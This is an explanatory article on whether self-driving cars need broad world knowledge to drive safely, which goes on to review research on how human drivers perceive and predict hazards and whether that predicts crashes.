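# Does safe performance of a narrow task require broad world knowledge?

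## What the question asks

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Driving looks like a narrow task, and engineers have often built software that learns from driving and does nothing else. Developers and researchers disagree about whether such software can be safe on ordinary roads without the general knowledge of objects, people and causes that human drivers gain from the rest of life.

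In the stock example, a ball rolls out between two parked cars on a residential street, with nobody in sight, and a competent driver slows down at once. This takes knowledge that is mostly not about driving. The driver has to know that balls do not roll into roads unaided, that somebody, probably a child, was probably playing with this one, and that a child may run after a ball without looking. It also helps to know that a parked car can hide a child completely. At 25 mph a car covers 20 metres in under two seconds, so a driver who waits to see the child may react too late.

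In *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, the geographer John Adams (2015) quoted a 2012 claim that artificial intelligence could not yet infer from a ball that a child might follow, and replied that progress had already made the claim out of date. He thought anticipating the child was easier than choosing how the car should respond. Driverless cars do face this danger. According to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child at under six miles an hour in Santa Monica in January 2026, after the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school.

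A programmer can write a rule for balls, and a neural network trained on enough recordings of balls and children could learn the pattern without representing a child's wish to get a toy back. Neither covers a scene that calls for the same caution but contains no ball. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare two roads on which a car's sensors report similar amounts of free space. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where traffic rules let the car use the space. The other runs past a school that has just let out, with a school bus waiting on the left and children likely to step out between parked cars on the right. The legal speed may be too fast there, and the safe speed depends on whether it is a weekday or a holiday. Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better at combining such information.

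### The terms

A *narrow system* is an AI system trained on data from one task and built to do only that task. It can be large or complex. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driking* (2026) reports that Waymo began with many specialised models (one to detect pedestrians, another to detect when a light turns green) and moved gradually to fewer, larger ones. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further, with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. An end-to-end network is still narrow if it was trained only on driving data.

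*Broad world knowledge* is knowledge of objects, people, institutions and causes that comes from outside the task, such as what floodwater does to a car. Much of it is tacit. The Next Web (2021) gives the example that a pile of glass on the road will not fly away as a car approaches, but a flock of birds probably will. Much of it also consists of default rules with exceptions. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) gives the example that drivers stop at red lights, but irresponsible drivers do not always.

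The definition depends on where the knowledge came from, which matters because the same fact can be learned in two ways. A person may know that children chase balls from having been a child, while a network may learn the equivalent from ten thousand clips of children doing it. So a good part of the dispute is about whether any amount of driving data that could be collected would contain enough of this knowledge for safe driving.

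An *open-world task* is one whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. Driving is an open-world task, but chess is not, because its rules fix every legal position. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), much of the difficulty of driving comes from its open-world nature: many road users interact over long periods under considerable uncertainty, and safety often depends on rare events.

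Those rare events make up the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in ten million miles. A car would then meet one of them every thousand miles on average, and almost never the same kind twice. A fleet that had driven 200 million miles, roughly the driverless total in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), would have met each kind about 20 times, which may be enough to learn from. But it would probably never have met a given kind of situation that occurs once in a billion miles, and there may be many of those too.

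Developers can shrink the problem by limiting where and when a car operates. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, including place, speed and weather, in which a developer has designed a driving system to operate. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to industry terms, gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Cruise, General Motors' now-closed driverless-taxi service, in its early days stopped running in San Francisco at any hint of fog. Such a restriction keeps the car from having to drive in fog, but a ball can still roll into a well-mapped street in fine weather.

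The question of broad knowledge really matters only for cars with no human driver. According to *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a chart from the engineering body SAE International, a person using driver assistance is still driving and has to watch the road, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. That person supplies whatever knowledge the software lacks. Without a human driver, nobody in the vehicle is there to do that. Waymo regards the move from assistance to full autonomy as a "false summit", which the electric-vehicle news site Electrek read as a rebuke to Tesla in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*.

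### Where the knowledge has to be

"Safe driving requires broad world knowledge" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

In the most demanding version of the question, the car must have broad knowledge available while it drives. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a driving model built from a vision-language model (a general-purpose model that handles both images and text). It argues that such a model should learn to drive without losing the broad knowledge it needs for open-ended situations. After driving training, the model averaged 66.41 on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and recognition, compared with 67.40 for the general model used as the comparison, so it kept most of that knowledge. *C-TRAIL* (2026) instead describes planning software that queries a language model for common-sense knowledge about the scene, then estimates how far to trust the answer before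 using it to plan a path.

A weaker version requires only that the knowledge went into training. Someone who knows about children and balls can fill a simulator with such scenes, and a network trained there may learn to brake for balls without access to the reason. Any contribution from the simulator comes before the trip. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey, describes generating synthetic dangerous scenarios in this way because real-world driving yields too few of them. A single large model powers Waymo's driver, simulator and "critic", according to the notes to *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), an episode of the podcast Training Data with the company's co-chief executive.

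The weakest claim is that the knowledge must exist somewhere in the whole system, including the people who build and run it. Engineers supply some of it when they draw detailed maps or decide that self-driving cars won't drive in fog. Remote staff supply more. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), counts three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: agents whom passengers can call, staff who can send a car commands (for example, to ignore a missing green light when camera images show that the power is out), and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open.

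Brooks also describes an incident from November 2025, when a delivery truck stood outside his house on a steep San Francisco street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came downhill and tried to squeeze by. Brooks feared for the delivery driver behind the load, so he walked straight at the car until it backed off, and had to do this three times. He writes that any human driver would have worked out that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have turned around. The car eventually turned around, and Brooks inferred that a remote worker had told it where to go. If he was right, the car lacked the relevant knowledge, and the remote worker supplied it a few minutes late.

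A delay was acceptable there because the car could stand still. The ball leaves the car less than two seconds to react, which is too short for a remote worker to look at the images and reply. For hazards like this, whatever the people know has to reach the car beforehand in some usable form, so the arrangement version becomes close to the training version or to a hand-written rule.

An argument about one version may not apply to the others. A car that drives safely with no general-purpose model on board would count against the first version but not the other two. The arrangement version is hard to show false, since people with an ordinary knowledge of the world have designed every driverless car on the road. It leaves open how much of that knowledge people must supply, and how quickly.

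### Required, and safe

Much of the evidence is too weak to show that safe performance requires broad knowledge. If engineers add a general-purpose model to a car and the car drives better, they have shown that broad knowledge is useful. To show that it is necessary, they would need to rule out every narrow system that could do as well, including ones with far more driving data, better sensors or a smaller operating area. One sufficiently safe narrow system would refute the claim that broad knowledge is necessary, though such knowledge could still be useful.

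"Safe" is also ambiguous. It can mean safer than the average human driver, and the companies cite their crash records as evidence that their cars meet this standard. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes where its cars operate. "Safe" can also mean safe in every situation that a competent human handles. A car can meet the first standard and fail the second, because most miles are ordinary and because human drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, which lowers the average. Brooks's delivery truck is the kind of case the second standard covers, but it would not appear in a count of injuries because nobody was hurt.

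In *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, the pseudonymous forum writer kraemahz (2022) framed the choice between the two standards by asking whether above-average driving in normal traffic makes up for worse-than-human driving in the extremes. The answer depends partly on the factual question of how often the extremes come up and how bad they are, and partly on what a society is willing to accept from a machine.

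### The positions

Most of the published argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. AGI requires more than broad knowledge. A system might know a great deal about children, floods and schools and still be unable to run a business or do original science. Someone can therefore think that driving requires broad knowledge but not AGI.

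In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Rodney Brooks used self-driving to check expectations of general AI. He argued that an AGI with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive a car, among other things, so AGI cannot arrive before machines can drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, was then saying that driverless cars would spread slowly over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and called this "a very low bound". He did not claim that cars need AGI, and said so when a reader took the argument that way. Another reader thought full autonomy would take almost complete AGI, and Brooks replied that he was not so sure. He expected cities to change their roads to suit the cars.

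Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, treats driving as a case study in how AI moves from demonstration to product. In June 2025 he warned against believing that self-driving is solved, as Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025) reported. That October he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a flawless Waymo ride around 2014 had convinced him the technology was very close. He explains the decade that followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% of the time two, and 99.9% of the time three. Each nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures and, in his experience, takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

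Patel offered a different explanation. He suggested that much of the decade may have gone into developing robust perception and enough common sense to cope with, say, a person waving traffic down the road, and that today's general models may already supply both. Karpathy doubted how much these models supply without extra work. He described driving as a special-purpose task that may even be harder to build for, because the ability does not emerge from more general work that developers are already doing at scale. He added that the driverless services have not quite removed the person, only "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them".

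Others hold that full self-driving is about as hard as general AI. They usually call it "AGI-complete", meaning that solving it would require solving general intelligence. kraemahz grants that cars can follow lanes and avoid obstacles in constrained cities, but argues that without those constraints a car has to deal with sinkholes and landslides and predict other agents, some of them hostile people who box it in, throw paint at its cameras, or dress as road workers to rob it. Juergen Reers of the consulting firm Accenture told The Wall Street Journal that a car able to drive itself everywhere would need human-level AI. Elon Musk of Tesla makes a somewhat weaker claim. Electrek (2021) quotes him as saying that generalised self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI". He argues in Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet* that this is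 because the whole road system exists for biological brains with eyes.

The opposing forum view is that driving is narrow enough to do without general intelligence. In the replies to kraemahz, the commenter ChristianKl argued that a car only has to make the kinds of decision that people make in a few seconds, which leaves out a lot of what an AGI could do. Another commenter, quanticle, doubted that humans cope especially well with the hostile scenarios either, and thought the remedy was to design cars around the rules people actually follow instead of the written ones. Those unwritten rules can be local. ChristianKl relayed an account from a woman who grew up in Karachi, where drivers waiting at a red light on an empty road pull away if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, to avoid being mugged.

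A task can feel easy to a person and still be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, because evolution has made humans extremely good at perceiving the world and reacting quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had lost a string of bets on the arrival of robotaxis, made this argument in *Self driving car bets* (2023). He used it to question why people who think driving is narrow often expect AI to master it well before, for instance, software engineering. He also thought driving was unusual among jobs, even for humans, because it is easy most of the time and the most important part is not making a mistake in the few moments when it is hard.

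## Hazard perception: what experienced drivers notice, and whether it prevents crashes

Hazard perception is the ability to spot and anticipate situations that may become dangerous. A driver uses it when braking for a ball in the road before any child appears. Researchers have studied it for more than 50 years, and Britain, the Netherlands and parts of Australia test it before they let people drive without restrictions. This research gives a rough measure of what drivers know about danger, separate from how well they handle a car, and can be used to check whether drivers who know more crash less.

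### How the test works

Britain added a video test to its driving theory exam in November 2002. The candidate watches a road from the driver's viewpoint and presses a button on noticing a "developing hazard", meaning something that will force the car carrying the camera to slow down or steer away. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, describe a clip in which the car approaches a narrow bridge as an emergency vehicle comes the other way. The scoring window opens when the vehicle's blue lights come into view and closes when it has reached the bridge and the conflict is obvious. A press in the first of the window's five parts earns five points, a press in the second earns four, and so on down to one. A press outside the window earns nothing, so pressing at the start of every clip doesn't help, and software can disqualify candidates who press too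 often.

Australian researchers use a version that also records what the driver noticed. Goodhew, Edwards and colleagues (2024) gave this test to 147 young drivers for *Cognitive predictors of hazard perception in young provisional drivers*. The drivers watched 30 clips and clicked on any road user likely to get in the camera car's way. Their score was the average time they took to respond. A missed hazard counted as a very slow response (the average plus three standard deviations), because otherwise a driver who never noticed a hazard could score better than one who noticed it late. Everyone also did a plain clicking task so that the researchers could distinguish slow anticipation from slow clicking.

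Researchers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to decide how slow a driver's responses must be to fail the test. For each possible cut-off, they calculate the share of drivers with a past crash who would fail and the share of crash-free drivers who would pass. A stricter cut-off fails more of the drivers who have crashed, but also more of those who haven't. The curve plots this trade-off, and the researchers choose the cut-off that does best on both measures together. Because this cut-off is fitted to the drivers who supplied the data, it will probably predict crashes a little less well among new drivers.

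According to Raftery and Wundersitz's *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (2026), test developers film ordinary driving, ask experts to find the hazards, and often keep only the clips on which experienced drivers beat novices. When a finished test separates the two groups, this is therefore partly because developers chose clips that do. The gap can also be small. When Helman and colleagues tried 18 hazards from the British test on 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners, the experienced drivers averaged 55.6 out of 100 and the learners 48.3. The learners did better on two of the hazards.

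Learners noticed most of the hazards. They responded inside the window 84% of the time, compared with 86% for the experienced drivers, so the groups differed mostly in how early they pressed. *Road user hazard perception tests* (Moran, Bennett and Prabhakharan, 2019), a review of 49 studies, is consistent with this. It found that timed responses to video consistently separated groups of road users, while asking people to point out where the hazard was did not.

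A driver's response time depends both on when the driver notices a hazard and on how dangerous the driver judges it to be. A confident driver may see the cyclist at once but delay responding because the situation looks manageable. Some researchers therefore prefer the hazard prediction test, in which the film stops and drivers predict what happens next.

### Do better scores go with fewer crashes?

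Queensland has used a video test in driver licensing since 2008. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, asked young drivers about their "active" crashes, those in which the car was moving but not being parked or reversed. Drivers who fell below an ROC-derived pass mark were 25% more likely to have such a crash in the year after the test (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%), after the researchers controlled for age, sex and amount of driving. The same drivers had been 17% more likely to crash before the test (6% to 29%). According to Raftery and Wundersitz, each additional second of response time was associated with a 21% rise in crashes over the following year.

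The association looks larger among older people. Horswill, Anstey and colleagues (2010), in *The crash involvement of older drivers is associated with their hazard perception latencies*, tested 271 drivers aged 65 and over. Those who took longer than 6.68 seconds on average to respond to hazards were 2.32 times as likely to report a crash in the previous five years (interval 1.46 to 3.22). After controlling for how much they drove, the ratio was 2.37 (1.49 to 3.28). But these crashes came before the test, so the study cannot show that slow responses led to them. Poor eyesight or general decline could also contribute to both slow responses and crashes.

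Both studies relied on drivers to report their own crashes, but a New South Wales study by Boufous and colleagues (2011) used police-reported crashes. It followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 and compared their crash records with the number of attempts they had needed to pass the state's test. Those who had failed at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (interval 1.27 to 2.63). Raftery and Wundersitz regard this as the best estimate available. Oddly, though, men who failed at least twice had 2.5 times the risk while women showed no increase, and the test did not separate safe from unsafe drivers until the third attempt. People may fail repeatedly because they read English poorly or take risks, and either could affect their crash records regardless of their hazard perception.

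The most quoted number in this field is the 11.3% fall in crashes that Horswill (2016), in *Hazard Perception in Driving*, credits to Britain's national hazard perception test. It covers drivers' crashes on public roads in the year after they took the test, excluding those during low-speed manoeuvres. The underlying research is *Cohort II* (Wells et al., 2008), a six-year survey for the Department for Transport that began with 42,851 learners. The test was introduced partway through the survey, so Wells and colleagues could compare new drivers who had taken it with new drivers who had not.

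That number is much less certain than its fame suggests. Kroll, Mackenzie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Creating a hazard-based training and assessment tool for emergency response drivers* that the lower end of its confidence interval is 0.3%, which is almost no effect. Raftery and Wundersitz report a different result from the same study: 3% fewer crashes of this kind for which drivers accepted some blame, and a 4.5% lower rate among the highest scorers than among the lowest scorers who still passed. About half of the drivers who were sent the first questionnaire returned it. Even if crashes did fall, better anticipation may not be the reason. Raftery and Wundersitz think a licensing test works mainly by delaying weak candidates, who then spend longer driving under supervision.

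Thomas and colleagues (2016) tested newly licensed Californians aged 16 to 18 before and after a short training session, and found that neither set of scores predicted police-reported crashes over a year. The test showed sequences of still images, and people clicked on the places that mattered. Moran and colleagues found that kind of measure less consistent than timing, so the null result may partly reflect the test.

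The link between hazard perception and crashes is probably real and fairly weak. Several studies with different weaknesses have results in the same direction, but a 25% higher crash risk doesn't identify dangerous drivers very well when crashes are uncommon. If 10 in every 100 drivers who pass crash within a year, then 12 or 13 in every 100 who fail will crash, and the other 87 or 88 will not. We would expect a fairly weak link even if the skill matters a lot, because crash records are noisy. They include drivers who were hit from behind, drivers who were drunk, and drivers who saw the hazard in good time but swerved into something else.

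Goodhew and colleagues gave young drivers standard tests of task switching, working memory, impulse control and attention across the visual field. None of these predicted how quickly the drivers spotted hazards, although scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as forgetting appointments, did. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized correlations but could have missed small ones. In older drivers, the visual attention test does predict hazard perception. Among young drivers, at least, general mental quickness does not seem to explain who spots hazards sooner, so something they have learned may explain more of the difference.

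### Where experienced drivers look

Cameras that track eye movements give some idea of what experienced drivers notice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers* says novices look mostly at the road right in front of them, while experienced drivers look far ahead and scan all around the road. Kroll and colleagues add that experienced drivers look sooner and more often at hazardous precursors, the clues that come before a hazard.

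In 2003 and 2005, Crundall and colleagues ran experiments in which police and ordinary drivers watched film of real emergency driving. The police drivers scanned more widely from side to side and spent more time looking at pedestrians, parked vehicles and side roads. Their skin also showed more of the small electrical changes that go with arousal, but they did not report more hazards. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the police may have seen the hazards early but not reported them because they thought they could deal with them.

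Parked cars and side road entrances are usually harmless, and nothing in their appearance draws attention to them. A driver who keeps checking them has to know, in some sense, what could come out. A driver who scanned widely without that knowledge would also look at shopfronts and trees.

Horswill writes that hazard perception appears to take decades of driving to acquire, and that even highly experienced drivers improve with training. Drivers probably learn slowly because ordinary driving presents few clear hazards and gives unreliable feedback. Raftery and Wundersitz report that test developers need hundreds of hours of film to collect enough usable hazards, so a commuter may drive for a long time between hazards clear enough to learn from. And a driver who passes a school too fast on a day when nobody steps out may conclude that the speed was safe.

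Crash rates fall much faster than hazard perception improves. *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) describes a study of 911 American high-school students, who reported 3.2 crashes per 10,000 miles during their first 250 miles of driving alone. By 1,000 miles the rate had fallen to about 0.7, and it then levelled off. Most of the improvement in safety came within months, long before hazard perception could have matured. The new drivers may have learned the most common and useful part of the skill early, but they were also getting used to the car and to driving alone, and the crash figures can't show how much each of these contributed.

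Age matters as well as mileage. Among 40,661 new drivers in Nova Scotia, the crash rate fell by a third between the first and sixth months after licensing. Among those aged 20 and above, it still fell by 27%. A 30-year-old who has just passed the test already knows that children run after balls and that buses let people off. This general knowledge evidently does not make someone a fully safe driver from the first day, so new drivers also need something they gain on the road.

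### What training changes

Training improves scores on hazard perception tests, as we would expect if the skill is learned. In research for the British exam, TRL, a transport research company, found that training brought learners' scores close to those of experienced drivers. Learners have to take part actively, since neither classroom lectures nor simply watching clips of hazards has improved scores. Horswill found that scores had not declined three months after one 35-minute session of active training.

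Some evidence suggests that the effect carries over to everyday driving. Horswill and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned drivers to a six-week online course or to no training, and recorded their ordinary driving with dashcams. The course included footage of real crashes, with exercises in predicting what would happen and working out how the drivers could have avoided it. An average of eight weeks after the course ended, trained drivers braked hard less often and sped less than untrained drivers. Harsh braking is an imperfect measure of danger, since braking hard is sometimes the right response.

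In the Californian trial by Thomas and colleagues, training improved test scores but had no overall effect on crashes over the next year. Trained men crashed nearly 25% less than untrained men. Trained women crashed slightly more than untrained women, but that difference could easily be chance. Because the trial found no overall effect, the benefit for men needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

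A larger British trial did not reproduce this result. In *Driver2020*, Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned learners to be offered either nothing or one of three kinds of help, one of which was hazard perception training in three online modules. The 769 drivers in the hazard perception group had almost the same number of crashes in their first year as the 925 in the control group. This is weak evidence against the training, because the comparison included everyone offered it, and many never took it up. The pandemic also disrupted driving tests and left the researchers with less than half the sample they had planned.

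*Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) used records and questionnaires from 2,372 people in the Netherlands who had learned to drive partly on simulators over a 15-year period. Some had taken about four hours of hazard training that included virtual crashes. They needed about 39 hours of lessons on the road, compared with 43 for the others, and 64% passed their driving exam at the first attempt, compared with 52%. But in the first year after licensing, 10% of the trained drivers reported an accident, compared with 9% of the rest. The study did not assign people to the training at random, and only 124 trained drivers supplied first-year accident data, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Its lead author works for the company that makes the simulators, so if anything he had reason to hope for a better result.

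Kuipers and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing hazard detection, a skill people can learn, from keeping a safety margin, a largely unconscious habit that depends more on emotion and motivation. In their view, a newly licensed driver may know exactly where a child could appear and still drive past too fast. This explanation is plausible, but a few hours of training may also be too little to replace years of experience.

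### Racing drivers

The other obvious possible explanation for why some drivers are safer is that they control their vehicles better. Racing drivers have far better control than most people, and in the early 1970s many enthusiasts assumed that racing drivers were also safer on public roads. The American road-safety agency considered a "Master Driver's License" that would have given privileges to drivers with proven high skill.

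In *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, Williams and O'Neill (1974) compared the ordinary driving records of Sports Car Club of America national competition licence holders in Florida, New York and Texas with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. In all three states, the racers had more crashes per driver, as well as more speeding violations, other moving violations and non-moving violations.

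The racers drove more, which explains part of the difference. *Driver Behavior* (1991), a chapter on traffic safety from Science Serving Society, reports that further analysis by Williams and O'Neill found that distance did not explain all of it. Self-selection is harder to rule out. People who enjoy speed are more likely to take up racing, and they might have crashed even more without the practice, so the study does not show that learning to control a car makes anyone more dangerous. But control does not guarantee safety, since a group with exceptional control still had a worse record than ordinary drivers.

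The chapter's explanation is that ordinary driving is "self-paced". Drivers choose how hard to make the task, so a more skilled driver can use the extra skill to go faster or overtake in heavier traffic. Bus drivers have less of this freedom because a timetable sets much of their driving. Among bus and streetcar drivers in Helsinki, crash rates did correlate with scores on performance tests, and a study of bus drivers in Calgary found a similar link between crashes and the ability to process information. But a British study of bus drivers found no statistically significant effect.

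A driverless car is more like the bus driver than the racer, because its developers can set how fast it drives and how much risk it takes. Better control should therefore do more for its safety than it did for the racers'. But to slow down for the right parked car, it also needs some equivalent of what the experienced drivers had learned about where trouble tends to come from.

Research on hazard perception does not settle whether experienced drivers rely on broad knowledge of the world or on knowledge specific to roads. In a hazard perception test, a driver who sees a row of parked cars and thinks a child might run out could press the button at the same moment as a driver who reacts from habit, and both would get the same score. Comparing novices with experts does not separate the two kinds of knowledge either, because everyone in these studies had at least 16 years of general experience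 before driving alone.

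## Anticipation: from seeing a scene to predicting it

Looking at a row of parked cars helps a driver little unless it changes what the driver expects to happen. Psychologists often describe the step from seeing to expecting with the theory of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s and 1990s. The theory has three levels. Perception is registering what is in the scene, comprehension is understanding what those things mean for the driver's goals, and projection is working out where they will be a moment later.

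*Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (Crundall, 2016) quotes an example from British guidance for learner drivers. A car parked at the side of the road starts to flash its indicator. An approaching driver has to see the light, understand that somebody wants to pull out, and foresee the car moving into the lane. A driver who only sees the light has no reason to slow down.

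### Measuring awareness, and the charge of circularity

In Endsley's measure, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the researcher stops a simulated task without warning, usually blanks the screen, and asks the participant what was there and what is about to happen. Critics object that this interrupts the task and tests memory as much as awareness. In a rival method, the task keeps running, participants choose when to take each question, and researchers treat slow answers as a sign of poor awareness. By 2005 one review had found more than 30 ways to measure situation awareness, so researchers did not agree on what they were measuring.

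A more basic objection is that the concept of situation awareness may explain nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that research on human error relies too much on everyday concepts that merely replace one label with another and that no evidence could refute. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, an editorial introducing a debate on the subject, describe the resulting circular reasoning. Investigators attribute an error to the operator's loss of situation awareness, then cite the error as evidence of the loss. If a crash report says that a driver "lost situation awareness" before hitting a cyclist, that may add nothing to the fact that the driver hit the cyclist.

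Endsley replied in 2015 that the criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings. In Carsten and Vanderhaegen's summary, she defends situation awareness as a distinct idea with theory behind it, says that it helps designers find what to improve, and denies that it blames the operator. Her 1995 definition, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, uses the term only for a state of knowledge and calls the process of reaching that state situation assessment.

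The definition makes the term clearer but leaves the reasoning circular, a problem that measurement can fix. If a researcher stops a film before anything has gone wrong and scores what the driver knows, the score doesn't depend on a later crash, and a study can check whether low scorers crash more. The charge of circularity therefore holds against investigators who infer lost awareness from an accident, and much less against researchers who stop the task and ask people what they know. Crundall uses the method without committing himself to the theory, and says that his results need not support it.

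### Asking drivers what happens next

The hazard prediction test applies this method to driving footage. The footage cuts to black just before a hazard develops, and the driver says what happens next. Jackson, Chapman and Crundall introduced the test in its present form in 2009. Drivers had to name the source of the hazard, say where it was and predict what it would do, with two points for each answer. A driver might get full marks for saying that the pedestrian on the left pavement is about to cross between two parked cars.

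Experienced drivers lose their advantage when researchers freeze the last frame instead of cutting to a black screen, because everyone then has time to search the picture for clues. With a black screen, only drivers who were already looking in the right place have the information.

Ventsislavova and Crundall (2018), in *The hazard prediction test*, filmed roads around Nottingham with four cameras so that viewers could also see the car's mirrors. In one clip, the car ahead pulls over, and a car visible in the right-hand mirror enters the blind spot as it starts to overtake. In another, a pedestrian's head shows above a row of parked cars. They cut the clips at three points and asked 61 drivers to type what would happen next. With the latest cut, which included a few frames of the hazard, drivers were right 72.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50.7% when the clips ended about 0.6 seconds earlier,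 and to 28.6% when they ended 1.2 seconds earlier. Much of what a driver can predict from a scene like this becomes predictable only in the last second or so.

In a multiple-choice version with the latest cut, learners scored 71.7%, new drivers 79.3%, drivers with up to six years' experience 88.9%, and those with more than six years 89.5%. The two most experienced groups may have scored about the same only because the clips were too easy for good drivers. Their similar scores don't contradict the evidence that hazard perception keeps improving for decades.

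In the prediction test, drivers only have to say what will happen. A driver who expects a pedestrian to step out but isn't worried about it can still score full marks, though the same driver might not press the button in the standard test.

Ventsislavova's *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries* provides the best evidence that this matters. It compares British, Spanish and Chinese drivers. About 150 drivers took a reaction-time test, and another 150 took a prediction test made from the same clips. Reaction times did not distinguish experienced from inexperienced drivers in any country, but they did differ by nationality, and Chinese drivers were the slowest. In the prediction test, experienced drivers did better in all three countries and the national differences disappeared. Chinese drivers rated the clips as less hazardous in both experiments. They apparently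 saw the same events coming but needed to see more danger before pressing the button.

The separation is not always so clear. In an earlier study, Malaysian drivers predicted fewer hazards than British drivers even when they only had to say what would happen. An Israeli study, *An online hazard prediction test demonstrates differences in the ability to identify* (2022), tested this more directly. Its 74 participants watched 26 clips from Tel Aviv, half of which contained a real hazard, and first said whether there was one. The researchers could then measure how well each driver distinguished hazardous clips from harmless ones, separately from how readily the driver answered "hazard" in general. Only the first measure predicted how well drivers foresaw events.

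### Does better prediction go with fewer crashes?

Horswill, Hill and Jackson (2020) asked Australian drivers to predict as many possible developments as they could after each clip. Experienced drivers predicted significantly more hazardous situations than novices, and drivers who reported no crash in the previous two years predicted significantly more than those who reported one. The crashes were self-reported and happened before the test, a weakness this result shares with several of the studies of hazard perception and crashes.

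The Israeli study points out that this version is about what *might* happen, while most prediction tests are about what *will* happen. It is fairly easy to notice that a car in a side road could pull out, but telling whether it is about to requires subtler clues. Knowing what might happen may be more useful for safety, because a driver can slow down for five possible hazards even if only one will develop.

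A newer study found no link between hazard prediction and crashes. In *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*, Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 225 drivers to a reaction-time test or a multiple-choice prediction test. Experienced drivers predicted 78% of the hazards and novices 48%, where guessing would give 25%. But drivers who had crashed predicted 65%, and drivers who had not predicted 64%. In the reaction-time test, drivers who had crashed responded more slowly. Ventsislavova and colleagues suggest that these drivers predict hazards as well as other drivers but differ in what they decide to do about them.

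That would fit the idea that keeping a safety margin is a separate habit from spotting danger. But only 34 people in the prediction group had crashed, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. In Lithuania, novices with better prediction scores did have fewer crashes. There is good evidence that prediction improves with driving experience, but less evidence that it prevents crashes than there is for the standard test, which itself has only a fairly weak link to crashes.

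### Visible clues and hidden people

Crundall divides hazards by the kind of clue that comes before them. In a behavioural prediction hazard, the source of the hazard is already visible and its behaviour is the clue. For example, a pedestrian with a bicycle glances over her shoulder as she nears a zebra crossing. In an environmental prediction hazard, something hides the source until the last moment. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked bus, the bus is the only clue beforehand.

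He showed ten clips of each kind to 15 novices and 15 more experienced drivers. Both groups found the visible hazards fairly easy, with only marginal evidence of a difference between them. The experienced drivers did about as well on the hidden hazards, but the novices did much worse. This accounted for most of the gap between the overall scores, which were 81.6% for the experienced drivers and 59.6% for the novices.

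Novices averaged 20.7 years old and experienced drivers 20.8, and all of them were undergraduates. The experienced drivers had about two and a half more years of driving, but the groups apparently differed very little in their general knowledge of the world. The novices surely all knew that a person can stand behind a bus, but they did not use that knowledge in time, while the experienced drivers did. General knowledge was again not enough, at least in this small group. The experienced drivers may have learned when to apply what they already knew, or a separate rule about large parked vehicles.

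Eye movements don't settle the question. In a 2012 simulator study by Crundall and colleagues, even driving instructors looked at hiding places later than at other clues. Crundall suggests that this may be efficient. A pedestrian on the pavement could step out at any time, so drivers need to check repeatedly, whereas a parked van matters only once they are close enough for someone stepping out from behind it to be a hazard. Experienced drivers may keep the van in their peripheral vision until then.

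He also found that novices did worse on clips averaging 44 seconds than on clips averaging 24 seconds, while experienced drivers did not. He takes this as a hint that experienced drivers use stored templates of hazardous scenes, which would make prediction less tiring. Using such a template would be closer to recognizing a learned pattern than to reasoning about who might be behind the bus.

### Expectation and surprise

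Situation awareness describes what a driver knows at one moment but does not explain when the driver will act. Johan Engström and colleagues took up that question in *Great expectations* (2018) by applying predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, to driving. The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its beliefs or its actions. A driver following another car expects that car's image to stay about the same size. If the car ahead brakes, its image grows faster than expected, and the driver can remove the error by braking too.

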